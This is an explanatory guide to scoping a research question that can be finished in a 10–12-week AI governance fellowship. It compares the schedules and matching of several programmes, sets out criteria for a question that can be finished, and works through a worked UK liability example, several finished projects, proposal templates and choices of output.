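# Choosing a research question that can be finished in a 10–12-week AI governance fellowship

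## How three-month AI governance fellowships work

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies make decisions about artificial intelligence, and how they could make better ones. It includes law, politics and economics, as well as technical work, because a regulator cannot enforce a limit on, say, computing power without a way to measure it. Short fellowships bring newcomers into this field. Each fellow is paid to spend about three months on one research project, with an expert adviser and alongside other fellows.

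Fellows' projects vary widely. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from the ERA programme in Cambridge, England, lists work on corporate criminal liability for advanced AI, incident reporting in UK public services, and historical precedents for a Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence. Another ERA fellow asked whether reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI models, makes it cheaper to spread training across many sites, which bears on whether inspectors could verify limits on computing power. Calvin Duff, who had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office, used his fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI. He later joined the fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, which lists him in *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

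### GovAI's seasonal fellowship

GovAI, an independent think tank with offices in London and Washington, DC, runs a three-month programme called the seasonal fellowship. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, the next London round runs for twelve weeks, from 18 January to 9 April 2027. Fellows work full time and in person for a salary of £12,000.

Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then choose their own project and agree on a short proposal with their supervisor. That leaves ten weeks, from the start of February, for research, writing and any revision. This is fifty working days, minus public holidays, seminars and time spent applying for jobs.

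A fellow who arrives without a question can get help finding one. *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)*, a 2026 GovAI job advertisement, lists collecting project suggestions from GovAI's staff and network as one of the manager's duties. During the exploration weeks, the fellow also gets advice from the two people GovAI assigns to help, who have different roles.

The supervisor is a subject expert from GovAI's team or wider network who has the main responsibility for feedback on the work itself. The research manager is a staff member who checks that the fellow has clear goals and a timeline, and that the project is progressing. The research manager also helps the fellow look for their next position. In London, one research manager takes 10 to 15 fellows per cohort and meets each of them every week. GovAI prefers research managers to have research experience but does not require it, so a fellow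 should count on the supervisor, rather than the research manager, to catch mistakes such as a misreading of EU law.

Fellows spend only part of the week on their project. GovAI also runs Q&A sessions with experts, weekly subject seminars, skills workshops, and work-in-progress meetings where fellows comment on one another's research. It encourages fellows to expand their professional network and talk to its staff about careers.

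A GovAI project can end in a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post, provided that it addresses an audience relevant to AI governance. These formats require very different amounts of work. An op-ed may run to a few pages, while a journal article normally goes through a review that will outlast the fellowship. A fellow's workload therefore depends on the form of the output as well as the research question.

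GovAI has no strict degree requirements. It looks for quality of work, relevant expertise, fit with the team and judgment, or at least signs that a candidate could develop them. Under judgment it lists the ability to choose between research directions and "good intuitions about the feasibility of different research directions". GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, the notice for the Washington round on the same dates, has almost the same wording. So several months before applicants would write a proposal, GovAI is already assessing whether they can judge if a project is workable. This is sensible because fellows choose their own questions, without a more experienced researcher checking the size first, and a fellow who discovers in week six that the data do not exist has half the fellowship left.

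### Growth

The programme has grown fast. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 36 seasonal fellows in 2024, 50% more than the year before. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the number for 2025 at 74 in the opening note by the director, Ben Garfinkel, and at 81 in the chapter on talent development. The higher number fits the rest of that chapter better. GovAI describes the growth there as 125%, which takes 36 to exactly 81, and its plan for about 100 fellows in 2026 as a rise of nearly 25%, which also fits 81 rather than 74. Much of the growth came from adding a third cohort, the first in Washington, in October 2025.

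Applications rose even faster, from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024 and 18,000 in 2025. In its 2026 job advertisement, GovAI reports nearly 20,000 applications a year for around 100 places. By these figures, roughly one applicant in 28 got in in 2023, compared with about one in 270 in 2024. The odds have since improved slightly, to about one in 200, because GovAI has been adding places.

More places are planned. London takes two cohorts a year of 40 to 50 people each, and GovAI's *DC Research Manager (Talent Development Team)* describes two a year of about 20 each in Washington. If all four fill, the total will be 120 to 140 fellows a year. GovAI lists summer 2027 rounds in both cities that again last twelve weeks, from 7 June to 27 August.

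Some fellows already have substantial experience in other fields. GovAI says its London cohorts have included senior officials, senior academics, lawyers, journalists and a Nobel Peace Prize nominee. "Newcomer" here means new to AI governance, and a lawyer with fifteen years of practice can finish some questions in ten weeks that a recent graduate cannot.

### Other programmes and their calendars

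Several other organisations run similar short fellowships. ERA, in Cambridge, takes 30 to 35 fellows per round across technical AI safety, AI governance and technical AI governance (ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions*). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) plans for up to 45 (*AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*). Pivotal, in London, had about 25 fellows in summer 2026. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) runs a winter fellowship with its EU law team, scheduled between February and April 2027.

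| Programme | Current round | Weeks | Where the question usually comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI, Research Track | 18 January to 9 April 2027 | 12 | The fellow |
| ERA | 18 January to 26 March 2027 | 10 | The fellow, with ERA's help |
| IAPS | 22 February to 14 May 2027 | 12 | The supervisor's existing work |
| Pivotal | From 18 January 2027 | About 15 | The mentor to whom the fellow applied |
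| LawAI, EU law | 1 February to 9 April 2027 | 10 | The team's priorities and the fellow's expertise |

The fellowships are similar in length but organized differently. Like GovAI, IAPS splits its twelve weeks into two and ten, but IAPS fellows spend the first two together in Washington, where they meet their supervisors, train and work on their project plans. ERA lasts ten weeks, though some of the planning happens earlier. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, after offers go out, staff work with the new cohort on project ideas and match fellows with mentors.

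Descriptions of these programmes go out of date quickly. ERA's winter round lasted eight weeks in 2026, according to the listing *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, and lasts ten in 2027. Pivotal ran for nine weeks in summer 2026, but tobias h, who posts its calls for applications on the forum LessWrong, announces about 15 weeks of full-time research for the round that starts in January. Advice from former fellows of either programme may therefore describe a much tighter schedule than new fellows will have.

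Some fellows can also keep working past the original deadline. More than half of the last IAPS cohort stayed on for another 4 to 12 weeks. Pivotal offers up to six months of further funding, mentorship and workspace for strong projects, and it approved about 90% of extension requests in the cohort before its spring 2026 call. ERA gives short extensions in selected cases and offers its top fellows funded positions of six months or more. LawAI allows up to five extra weeks, but without mentorship. GovAI does not advertise an extension to its seasonal fellowship, though it has a separate one-year Research Scholar role.

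Fellows may get extensions partly because three months is too short. But Pivotal reserves its extensions for strong projects, so they seem to be more for work that is going well than for work that is late, and some fellows surely stay on to begin something new. The figures do show that, at least at IAPS, fellows often continue past the official end date. A GovAI fellow has less reason to plan on extra time.

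### Who brings the question

For somebody choosing a research question, the differences in matching matter more than a week or two on the calendar.

GovAI and ERA select fellows before matching them with a supervisor or mentor. GovAI then pairs each fellow with a supervisor, and the fellow proposes the project. After accepting fellows, ERA runs a short onboarding process to learn about their backgrounds, goals and first ideas, then looks for mentors with relevant expertise. Fellows may suggest names, but the research manager makes the final match, and ERA doesn't guarantee a particular mentor. ERA's mentors hold a weekly hour-long call, point fellows to relevant literature and contacts, and advise on whether and where to publish. Its research managers handle project management and comment on the research itself when they know the subject. Many of them could be mentors themselves, so the two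 roles are less distinct than at GovAI.

Pivotal used to select fellows and then find them mentors. In 2025 it switched to a "mentor-first" approach, in which applicants apply to one or more named researchers (Pivotal, 2025). The 2026 application had a separate section for each mentor, and shortlisted candidates did a work task specific to that mentor. In the organisers' experience, a strong match with one mentor can often matter more than an applicant's overall background.

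IAPS typically places fellows in a supervisor's existing line of work after asking about their preferences, and mentors have the final say on whom they take. Fellows on its research track still scope a question with the supervisor in the first weeks, and they own the analysis and the writing. IAPS accepts only a limited number of independent project proposals per cohort, from people with an especially strong idea and the skills to pursue it alone. LawAI's topics also follow its team's priorities, though it welcomes other suggestions with a clear connection to them. In GovAI's Applied Track, fellows take on non-research projects that GovAI or a partner organisation has pitched.

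A fellow who joins a supervisor's workstream is less likely to end up with a hopeless question, because an expert already cares about it and has probably thought about it for some time. But the fellow also has less freedom to choose. A tax lawyer with an unusual idea about AI and tax may find no mentor on the list who works on anything near it, while at GovAI or ERA that idea could become the project. Fellows there also take on more of the risk, and they have to narrow the question in a couple of weeks, or in the months before arrival, which a mentor elsewhere would have partly done in advance.

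### Research and careers

These programmes have two purposes. GovAI says in its annual report that it produces analysis to inform decision-makers and develops people to relieve the shortage of expertise in the institutions that make the decisions. A seasonal fellow is supposed to contribute to both within twelve weeks.

These fellowships lean more towards developing careers than producing research. At GovAI, the talent team runs the fellowship, and research managers are responsible for fellows' job searches as well as their projects. GovAI's annual reports track fellows mostly by where they went to work. IAPS calls its fellowship a "talent development program". But these organisations also take the projects seriously. IAPS wants projects that could influence national and global policy, and ERA expects written output to be rigorous, clear and useful for decisions.

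The two purposes are often compatible, since a good policy brief is also useful to show an employer. They can conflict when fellows decide how to spend their time and which question to study. ERA's eight-week programme in 2025 included more than 30 speakers and more than 15 workshops, or more than five events a week. A fellow who attended them all would have met many useful people but had less time to write. The choice of question can involve a similar trade-off. A fellow might have to choose between spending ten weeks on a memo that one civil servant needs and nobody else will read, and spending them on a public report in a fashionable area under the fellow's own name. The memo might do more good, but the report might do more for the fellow. A hard question in an unfamiliar subject might teach the fellow the most but produce the weakest paper.

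Organisers know that a fellowship's success as training is poor evidence that it produces useful research, and vice versa. Pivotal's fellows rated its programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality, but Pivotal cautioned that such scores are easy to game and are not the same as research impact. A modest paper by a fellow who then gets a good job in government can satisfy someone who regards the fellowship mainly as training, but someone who wants the research itself to be useful will ask for a different question or more than twelve weeks.

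## What makes a research question finishable and worth answering

A topic, such as AI liability or data centres in the Gulf, is too broad for any single piece of work to settle. A research question is narrow enough that the fellow can say in advance what would count as an answer. For example, Amelia Michael, a researcher at GovAI, asked whether a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre would cost less to build and run in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. The Emirates could only be cheaper, more expensive or about the same, and according to GovAI she found that total costs were about the same.

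An open-ended aim is harder to spot than a topic because it looks like a plan of work. A researcher who supervised ERA fellows cites a proposal to "come up with gaps in the evals space", where evals are tests of what an AI model can do and how it behaves. There is always another gap to find, so the fellow never knows when to stop and may spend months on high-level ideas without producing anything specific.

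A research question is easier to finish if it covers a finite list. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that twelve companies had a published safety framework in May 2025, meaning a policy for keeping the risks from their most advanced models acceptable. A fellow interested in gaps in evals could ask which of the risks in those twelve documents have no public test, and would be finished after checking all twelve.

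### Four conditions

Supervisors' advice and fellows' finished projects suggest four conditions for a question that one person can finish in about ten weeks:

- The fellow can describe the possible answers before starting.
- The sources are finite and within reach.
- The fellow already knows the method, or can learn it in days.
- Half the work would still be useful to somebody.

In the first week, a fellow can check whether a question has possible answers by drafting the paper's last paragraph or an empty version of its main table. If they can't draft either, they probably still have a topic rather than a question. A clear question also makes it easier to get help. In *On Governing Frontier AI Models*, an account of her summer at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Malou van Draanen Glismann writes that setting up her own paper and recruiting collaborators for it taught her how important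 a clear question is.

Even a finite set of sources may be out of reach. Companies keep most of their internal safety documents private, and officials may take a month to answer an interview request, or never answer. Michael had a milder problem, since nobody had yet built a data centre of 100 megawatts or more in the Emirates and public data were sparse, so GovAI calls her estimates provisional. She could still answer her question because she was estimating the cost of a hypothetical data centre and didn't need the accounts of a real one, which did not exist.

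Whether a method is feasible depends on the fellow. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025) notes that some fellows took up topics new to them while others extended their previous work, and the first group has to fit the learning into the same weeks. Judging a project by its title is risky for the same reason. In ERA's summer 2026 cohort, Prakriti Bandhan worked on the criteria AI companies should use to decide whether a risk is acceptable under one commitment of an EU code of practice. Yolanda Jinxin Ma's title, "China's Role in Global AI Governance and Its Implications on the Global South", sounds broad enough for a book, but Ma had spent nearly a decade at the UN Development Programme and may well have had a small question in mind.

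Homewood and colleagues' paper is a good model for the last condition, though it isn't a fellowship project and, with fourteen authors, doesn't show how much one person can do. They split the subject of outside compliance reviews into six practical questions, such as who could conduct a review and what the reviewer could disclose. If they had answered only three, they would still have had something to publish. They also state what they leave out: reviews of whether a framework is good enough, reviews by a company's own staff, and reviews that the law requires. A fellow who writes down similar exclusions can point to them when a commenter suggests another chapter.

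Even research questions suggested by experts vary widely in size. *Some AI Governance Research Ideas*, a collection from people at GovAI, includes projects that would take a few months and others that could fill a PhD or several years. Its entries range from one on the lessons of "broader impact statements" to one titled "Transformative AI and the Challenge of Inequality".

### Who would use the answer

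A question can meet all four conditions and still waste ten weeks if nobody in particular can act on the answer. The ERA supervisor considers this one of the most common reasons research adds nothing: someone writes 20 to 50 pages on an interesting subject, then realises they have no audience. He advises fellows to think of specific people the work should affect, such as officials at a particular agency, and to have a way of reaching them. Ideally the fellow talks to a few of them before starting.

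Some IAPS fellows in 2024 had an audience from the outset because they worked on ongoing policy processes in which someone was already waiting for comments. Christopher Covino wrote recommendations on a document from NIST, the American standards agency. Amin Oueslati led a think tank's contribution on risk assessment and mitigation to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The drawback is that few people will read a consultation response once the consultation closes.

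An AI governance researcher, writing near the end of his PhD, suggests another test. If the research went as well as possible and produced a strong, unexpected conclusion, should anyone do something differently, such as pass a regulation or change a company's strategy? This test rules out projects that pass the audience test. For example, a civil servant might happily read a history of the phrase "frontier AI", but it is hard to think of a finding about it that would change their work.

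ILINA's *JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)*, from a fellowship programme focused on Africa and the wider Global South, sets a similar standard for projects on whistleblowers. A strong proposal identifies a specific unresolved question, explains why existing research hasn't dealt with it, and has clear implications for who gets protection and when. All of this advice seems sensible, but it comes from the experience of people who have watched projects fail, not from data about which research decision-makers used.

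The ERA supervisor allows three exceptions. A fellow may choose a project to build expertise, even if nobody else needs the result. It can also be worth spending months clearing up one's own confusion about a question such as whether evals will help at all. Finally, some work is for a future audience, because governments may suddenly become much more worried about AI and have only weeks to decide what to do, and it would be too late to start the research then.

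The case for building expertise is strong in programmes that exist largely to train people. The case for preparing for a future audience is easier to abuse, since almost any paper might interest someone one day. A fellow who relies on it should at least be able to name an event that would make people want the work, such as a serious accident or a new treaty negotiation.

### Narrow questions and laborious work

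The doctoral researcher thinks newcomers tend to take on too much. They can become expert enough on a narrow problem to say something others can rely on, but he warns that a newcomer who chooses a broad problem may be the 10,000th best-qualified person in the world to write about each part of it.

He also recommends empirical work, especially important work that is tedious. Newcomers are unlikely to beat established researchers at theory, but they have more time and more patience for drudgery. He interviewed about 40 AI researchers for his PhD, and as a result people came to see him as an expert on certain topics. When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2, many AI researchers on Twitter reacted badly, and he spent a day collecting and cataloguing their tweets. The catalogue was already useful at that point, and colleagues were more excited about it than he expected, so he added some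 regressions and later made GPT-2 a case study in his PhD.

AI tools have weakened part of this argument. In a randomised trial of AI tools for legal work, GovAI researchers and colleagues found productivity gains of 34–140% on most of the tasks they tested. Such tools let a fellow attempt a larger set of documents, but they do the same for everyone else. If an official can get a passable comparison of three laws from a chatbot in a morning, a fellow's comparison has to be more reliable or include something the chatbot can't get, such as interviews.

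Checking AI output takes time too. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues used AI for coding, copyediting and analysing logs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), and report verifying its output at each phase. A fellow who has AI sort 300 documents should set aside days rather than hours to check a good sample by hand.

### Questions that go out of date

AI progress can also make a research question outdated. According to GovAI's annual report, language models have already passed capability thresholds relevant to biological risk that experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. A fellow who in 2025 planned a paper on preparing for those thresholds would have had to rewrite it.

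Policy also moves quickly. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares AI companies' existing practices with the safety and security measures in the third draft of the EU code. The code's writers can still change a draft, so a timely comparison may be worth more than a later and better one. But each new draft makes part of the comparison obsolete.

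A fellow can set a cut-off date to avoid rewriting the paper every time a legislature acts, although this won't keep the findings current. For example, *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American state bills with international approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, covers developments up to June 2026. The fellow can also check when the relevant decision is due, because a paper written for a consultation is no use after the consultation closes.

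### An illustration: AI developers' liability in the UK

A Pivotal fellow with a legal background started with liability and tort law for AI companies, particularly in the UK. He spent the first three of his nine weeks writing subquestions and outlines because he didn't have time to answer everything he wanted to. The example of narrowing below is invented and doesn't describe his project.

| Limit | Choice | Left out |
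|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | England and Wales | Scotland, Northern Ireland, the EU |
| Harm | Physical injury by a criminal who misuses an AI model | Financial loss, discrimination, accidents |
| Legal doctrine | Duty of care in negligence | Breach, causation, product liability, contract |
| Sources | House of Lords and Supreme Court decisions since 1970 on liability for other people's acts | Lower courts, foreign cases |

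The question becomes whether, under the law of England and Wales, the developer of an AI model owes a duty of care to someone whom a criminal injures with the model's help. English law doesn't usually make people liable for failing to stop a stranger from harming someone else, but there are exceptions, such as when the defendant had control over the wrongdoer. The answer could therefore be yes, no, or only in certain circumstances. For example, a court might distinguish a company that runs a model on its own servers, and can cut a user off, from one that lets anybody download it.

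Each limit removes a lot of work. ILINA lists an open question about which precautions are technically feasible and sensible to expect from developers. That question is relevant to breach, and a lawyer would need weeks of technical reading or a co-author to answer it. The duty of care needs mostly legal reading, so a lawyer trained in England could begin at once, though a political scientist would do better to choose another question.

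The question also has a plausible audience. According to *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a forum post, the British government announced in July 2024 that it intended to regulate advanced AI. The post adds that the government had not yet introduced a bill, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had the task of analysing gaps in existing regulation. If the project went as well as possible and argued convincingly that the courts would find no duty, those officials would have a specific gap to consider. A fellow should check in the first week that the analysis is still under way. If the project stalled halfway, an annotated list of the leading cases would still save the next researcher time.

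### Thirty working days

GovAI's winter 2027 round leaves 50 weekdays after the exploration weeks. Assuming that seminars, meetings and other events take a fifth of those, and that getting comments and editing take another ten days, 30 remain. Good Friday and Easter Monday also fall within the round, which leaves 28.

The liability question would just about fit into 30 days. If the list comes to 20 judgments at half a day each, reading them will take ten days. Textbooks and articles will take another four, and reading about how developers release and monitor their models will take three. Drafting will take ten, which leaves three spare days, or one after subtracting the holidays. Adding Scotland would use up the spare days, and adding product liability would probably require a second fellowship.

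### Four finished projects

Calvin Duff's GovAI project, on Chinese coverage of four Western essays, meets the conditions well. In AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), he reports that 85% of his 61 sources took no position on the essays' content and that only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four. The sources were public, and Duff could read them because, according to IAPS, the Foreign Office had trained him for two years in Cantonese and written Chinese. He could have covered two essays instead of four and still had an article. He also names participants in official and unofficial talks with China as people who could use the findings, because they may be able to skip the basics.

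Duff's article also shows the drawback of a narrow question. Many readers would rather know whether Western essays influence Chinese policy. Duff argues that the commentators may have significant influence on policymakers and AI companies, but his 61 sources can't establish that because they show only what Chinese readers could see. He was right to choose the question he could answer, but citing the article as evidence of that influence would go beyond what he found.

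Iyngkarran Kumar worked on *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* as a GovAI winter fellow. In it, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many AI models will exceed the training-compute thresholds at which certain rules apply. They estimated that 103 to 306 models would pass the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, compared with about 30 in April 2025. If that is roughly right, regulators may need more staff or a different threshold, so the project easily passes the best-result test.

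Kumar and Manning used one public dataset as their main source and fitted their model to 296 entries from 2017 to 2023. When two estimates of how fast computation was growing disagreed, they gave one three times the weight of the other, called the choice subjective, and put the results for other weightings in an appendix. Trying to settle the disagreement first might have taken the whole fellowship. They say their counts are probably too low because the dataset includes only notable models. They also warn that regulators can change the thresholds. They partly guard against this by also forecasting how many models will come within a factor of ten of the largest one to date, which doesn't depend on a fixed legal threshold.

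A team can take on a larger question than a single fellow can. Four people investigated twenty jurisdictions for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Machado and colleagues, 2026), as part of a programme run by Arcadia Impact. According to *Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce Summer 2026 cohort*, participants give eight hours a week for twelve weeks, or 96 hours each. If the four kept to those hours, they had 384 between them, or about two and a half working days per jurisdiction. At that rate, a single fellow with 30 days could cover twelve jurisdictions. But the team also had a codebook, which sets out what to record for each jurisdiction, and at least a dozen outside people who helped check the findings. A lone fellow would have to find similar help or rely on their own reading of unfamiliar legal systems.

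The comparison with the draft EU code was also partly fellows' work, since three of its eight authors were fellows of the research programme MATS. Stelling and colleagues went through sixteen commitments and collected relevant passages from companies' public documents for each measure. They could have stopped after eight commitments and still had a result to present. The project's weakness was that it depended on a draft that other people could rewrite at any time.

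All four projects fit the conditions, but this is weak evidence that the conditions predict success. A fellow whose question proves unworkable in week six usually leaves no paper to examine, and some of those questions may have looked just as good in week two.

### Whether to defer to senior researchers

The doctoral researcher also claims that 80–100% of newcomers' project ideas are bad. He advises them to pay close attention to what interests senior people and to work on that. One critic objected in the comments that some young researchers have great ideas and should pursue them, and that the advice is partly a recipe for getting senior researchers' attention. The advice may suit AI governance, where senior researchers can divide big problems into smaller ones and hand them out, but it suits fields without settled methods less well.

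The critic's larger worry was that people who defer for years lose the questions they came with. He suggested that this had happened in physics, where students curious about the foundations of quantum mechanics were told for decades to stop wondering and calculate. He thought they might otherwise have discovered much of quantum information theory sooner.

Another commenter defended the advice. He guessed that over 95% of new AI PhD students at Berkeley, a very selective programme, have bad ideas in this sense. He thought this was mostly because they don't know the existing work, misunderstand what the field is trying to do, or lack hands-on experience, and that cleverness doesn't make up for these gaps. He wanted people to defer for about three years and then trust their own intuitions. He also wanted those who take an idea from a senior researcher to keep going back to that researcher, because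 the benefit comes from repeated feedback.

Neither side had data, and the percentages are guesses. The critic pointed out that the guess about Berkeley wouldn't settle the matter even if it were right, because nearly everyone's later ideas are better than their first. What matters is whether people wish they had spent more time on their seniors' ideas and less on their own.

For a short fellowship, the defender has the better case, because ten weeks is too little time to discover alone that an idea was bad. Duff got his project idea from his supervisor, and this doesn't seem to have harmed him. But senior people's judgment is more reliable on some matters than on others. A supervisor who says that a question will take a year has probably seen similar projects overrun, and the fellow should believe the estimate. If a supervisor finds a question dull, they may just have different interests,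 and a fellow who still wants to pursue it could ask someone else before giving it up.

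## Agreeing the question with a supervisor and choosing the output

A GovAI fellow has about ten working days to turn a broad interest into a question that a supervisor accepts. Advisers each describe only part of this process, but their suggestions can be put in order.

### From several topics to one proposal

The researcher who supervised ERA fellows suggests that undecided fellows spend about two weeks on shallow reviews of several topics, then the remaining six or so on their favourite. GovAI fellows also have to write their proposal in the first two weeks, so their reviews must be quicker, perhaps a day each for four topics. A day is enough to find two or three recent papers, see which questions they leave unanswered, and check whether the necessary documents or data exist.

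The doctoral researcher advises writing down at least ten project ideas and asking somebody senior to rank the best few. Each idea should include a first framing of the problem and a guess at the argument or result. He thinks people respond to a single idea with polite interest, which tells the fellow little. Telling someone that their seventh idea is better than their second is easier than telling them that their only idea is dull.

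He also watches for signs of real interest. At a GovAI meeting, he once mentioned that AI researchers were borrowing the computer security argument that publishing a weakness helps people fix it, and that this argument might not hold for AI. A colleague called the point interesting and original, and it grew into his most successful paper. But colleagues were lukewarm about an early version of another idea, on controlling access to AI models, until they saw a draft. By then he had more experience and more reason to trust his own judgment. A newcomer with ten weeks should probably drop an idea that gets a lukewarm response.

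Once one idea looks strongest, the fellow can write an outline. The ERA supervisor often starts his own projects by writing one or two pages on his motivation and current thinking and sending them to about ten people. He recommends saying what kind of feedback would help, such as whether the direction is worthwhile or whether a particular argument works. Fellows who are nervous about writing to senior people can start with less intimidating readers and ask them who else should see the outline. Sharing it early is meant to catch problems that would change the project before the fellow has spent months on it.

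One commenter on his post thought it could be reasonable to spend half of a project talking to people, especially its intended audience. They can explain their constraints at the start, help refine the ideas in the middle and use the work at the end. Half is too much for a project that depends on reading 20 judgments, but it might suit a memo for a small group of officials.

The fellow then agrees the proposal with the supervisor. GovAI's research managers and wider team also offer to help decide which project and output would be most valuable. The proposal needs to be only a page or two long. The table shows what it could contain, using the invented project on AI developers' liability and the working days estimated for it earlier.

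| Part of the proposal | Entry for the liability project |
|---|---|
| Question | Does an AI developer owe a duty of care to someone whom a criminal injures with the model's help? |
| Possible answers | Yes, no, or only if the developer can cut the user off |
| Method and sources | 20 judgments, with the same notes on each |
| Exclusions | Scotland, breach, causation, product liability |
| Audience | Officials looking for gaps in AI regulation, and the name of one who has agreed to read a draft |
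| Output | A 15-page public report and a two-page memo |
| Smallest useful version | An annotated list of the ten leading cases |
| Dates | Reading finished by 2 March, full draft to commenters by 19 March, final version by 9 April |
| Likeliest cause of failure | The judgments turn on facts that have no parallel in AI |

The supervisor is the right person to check most of these entries, particularly whether the list of cases is complete. The research manager can judge the dates without knowing any law.

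### A Pivotal fellow's nine weeks

The lawyer who studied AI liability at Pivotal has described how this went in practice. He was almost certainly in the round that ran from 3 February to 4 April 2025, because he started in February and Pivotal changed its matching system soon afterwards.

He received his offer in December and spent the weeks before the fellowship working out a direction with his research manager and looking for a mentor, Pivotal's word for a supervisor. Three or four good candidates were unavailable, and he didn't find someone suitable until near the start. Pivotal introduced its mentor-first system partly so that projects would be well scoped from the beginning.

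While narrowing the question in weeks 1 to 3, he sent a short document to outside experts in law and AI governance and told them it would take 15 to 20 minutes to read. He took their comments and his own thoughts to his weekly meeting with his mentor, who had also given him papers to read and discussed which questions would be exciting to tackle. He calls these meetings central to his fellowship.

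He spent weeks 3 to 6 writing and circulating rough drafts. In peer-feedback sessions, three fellows at a time presented their work or shared a draft for comment. Most of the other fellows weren't lawyers, so he learned where his explanations of liability law were unclear. In weeks 6 to 9 he rewrote the paper, checked with his mentor that the argument made sense, and finished it.

The fellow's research manager didn't know the subject but checked that his process, use of time and general direction were sound, and sometimes noticed when something seemed off. His mentor dealt with the law and the argument. This is one successful fellow's recollection, and he admits that he can't remember the last weeks very clearly. Still, he spent a third of the fellowship narrowing a subject he was already trained in, which suggests that two weeks is tight for somebody new to their subject.

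### Three reports and a pre-mortem

PIBBSS, a research initiative that brings people from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy into AI safety, has tried a more formal way to keep projects on course. Its three-month fellowship is mostly for people who have a PhD or are close to getting one.

After the first round, in 2022, PIBBSS judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research. But by the end, fellows had turned too little of that progress into something others could read. The organisers suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame, because fellows sometimes aimed for papers when a forum post would have been quicker.

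Fellows in the 2023 round were asked for three project reports, at the start, middle and end. According to Nora and Dusan, who ran the round, each report set out the research goal, the plan, how the work was supposed to do good, and progress so far. It also included a pre-mortem, in which fellows imagined that their project had failed and explained why. For example, a governance fellow might write that the paper came out after the officials had finished their own analysis. The fellow could then call the officials in week one to ask when that analysis is due.

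The organisers, Nora and Dusan, believed that the reports increased both the amount and the quality of what fellows produced. The reports may have helped, but it is impossible to tell how much because other things changed in the same year. The average fellow had about three more years of research experience, the cohort shared an office for six weeks, and there was a closing symposium to prepare for. One of the 18 fellows still submitted no written work.

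The practice continued in some form in 2024, when PIBBSS listed "structured reporting throughout" among the programme's features. PIBBSS also found the outputs closer to publication than the year before, though the fellows were again more senior. Its call for the round that began in November 2026 mentions a final symposium and a proposal developed during the interviews, but no reports. The organisers may just have left them out of the advertisement. A fellow on another programme can still write such reports, since three one-page reports would take perhaps half a day in total.

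### Changing the question or cutting the scope

The middle report is a natural point to ask whether the project still makes sense. The ERA supervisor is happy for fellows to switch projects if they learn that the first is less valuable than they thought. He worries about fellows who drift between two projects, doing some of each, and realise a couple of months later that the more important one is unfinished.

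The doctoral researcher is keener on changing course. He compares early research to a start-up, which tests a rough product on customers and changes it dramatically if they don't want it. This worked well for him, but a PhD gave him much more time to change course than a fellowship would.

A fellow should change the question if somebody has already answered it, the sources don't exist, or the intended audience wouldn't act on any answer. If the question is still good but the work is slow, it is better to cut the scope. Suppose the liability fellow planned to read two judgments a day but manages only one. The full list would now take 20 days instead of ten, so the fellow should keep the ten most important cases and say so in the report. If the government publishes its own view on the duty of care in February, cutting cases won't help, but the fellow could keep the notes and ask instead whether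 the judgments support the government's view.

Changing the question midway leaves little time to answer the new one. A GovAI fellow who does so after five of the ten research weeks, and spends a week scoping the new question, has four weeks left, or 16 days at four project days a week. Comments and editing take ten of those days, which leaves six for all the reading and writing. From about the halfway point, a fellow should nearly always cut the project's scope rather than change the question, even if the result is less interesting.

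### Papers, memos and draft laws

Advisers disagree about what a fellow should produce. The doctoral researcher urges people to publish their work as an academic article, a public report or a blog post, rather than leave it in a private Google Doc. Others can then find it, cite it and build on it. Colleagues are also more willing to comment on work that is going to be published, and the prospect of publication forces the author to make it good. He makes exceptions for work that would be dangerous to publish and for work the author already knows people will read, for instance because they commissioned it.

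The ERA supervisor thinks too many fellows assume they must write a paper of 20 pages or more. He suggests policy memos, draft legislative text, short explainers and tools that officials could use. The Pivotal fellow agrees and mentions a memo to members of parliament or an instruction manual for policymakers. Both start from what the audience needs. The ERA supervisor adds that policymakers rarely come across research by chance, so the author has to email it to them or find somebody who knows them.

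The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a memo can be public and the doctoral researcher is content with a blog post. Their main disagreement is over whether a document that only three officials read is a good result. It can be if those officials are drafting the rule it addresses, but then nobody outside can correct its mistakes, so the supervisor has to be as strict as a journal's reviewers would have been.

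For most fellows the best choice is a short public report, with a memo drawn from it for the people who might act on it. The memo takes a day or two once the report is written. Starting with a journal article is riskier, as PIBBSS found in 2022. Pivotal's November 2025 call for applications, *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*, puts the usual output at 10 to 20 pages, which seems about right.

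### arXiv's rules

Many fellows plan to put their paper on arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post work without waiting for peer review. This has become harder, especially for short policy papers. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that arXiv's computer science section, where much AI governance work goes, now accepts review articles (summaries of existing research) and position papers (arguments for a view) only after they have passed peer review at a journal or conference.

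arXiv requires proof that a review paper has been accepted elsewhere and will probably reject it otherwise, according to The Decoder. arXiv had complained that many of the reviews it received were little more than annotated bibliographies, often written with AI. Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including those on the social effects of technology.

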